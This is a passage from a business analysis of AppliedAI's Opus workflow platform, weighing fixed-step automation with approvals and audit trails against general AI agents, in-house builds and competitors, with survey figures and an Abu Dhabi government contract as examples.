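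Splitting a job into fixed steps with checks between them is partly a way to cope with unreliable models. The 75-step chain described earlier is right less than half the time when each step is 99 per cent accurate. It would be right 93 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent accuracy per step and 99 per cent of the time at 99.99 per cent, leaving the checks with fewer errors to catch. A capable general agent can also handle a case that nobody planned for, such as a supplier that changes its legal name during onboarding, whereas a fixed workflow has to stop and ask a person or it sends the case down the wrong branch.

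Customers can also use general models to build their own version of Opus. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The share was 39 per cent in health care, 36 per cent at financial institutions and 19 per cent in insurance. A bank could ask a coding agent to write the fixed steps, rules and log as ordinary software that the bank would own. This threatens AppliedAI even if regulated companies always need fixed workflows, because they could build those workflows without Opus.

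AppliedAI replies that companies need controls whichever model they use. It promises approvals, permissions and an audit trail for every action, and says Opus works with a customer's existing systems and models. AppliedAI is right that companies need controls and integration. A better model doesn't record who approved a bank's loan, stop an employee from changing the lending rules, provide the licensed physician California's insurers need or connect itself to old databases. In Anthropic's survey, 46 per cent of technical leaders named integration as an obstacle, more than named any other, while 42 per cent named data quality and 39 per cent change management. Under the ADNOC agreement, someone still has to connect OpenAI's models to the oil company's data.

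Customers' need for controls and integration doesn't guarantee AppliedAI the work, which could also go to AI laboratories, cloud companies, other automation vendors or the customers' own engineers. In February 2026, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) chose Inception, not AppliedAI, to put AI into the government's back offices, starting with procurement and staffing. If Inception uses Opus for this work, AppliedAI's partnership could bring it some of the largest customers in the emirate. If Inception builds its own workflow software, AppliedAI will have a competitor that belongs to one of its shareholders.

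Opus has the best chance of keeping its value in high-volume work where the law or a supervisor prescribes certain steps. A bank that has tested a workflow and explained it to its supervisor has good reason not to replace it whenever a better model comes out. With a platform that works with any model, the bank can upgrade the model and keep the rest, though it would still have to test the new model on its own cases. AppliedAI is in a weaker position where the work varies a lot and mistakes have minor consequences, because a general agent needs less setup. A customer that pays for each completed case can also easily compare that price with the cost of building and maintaining the same workflow in-house.
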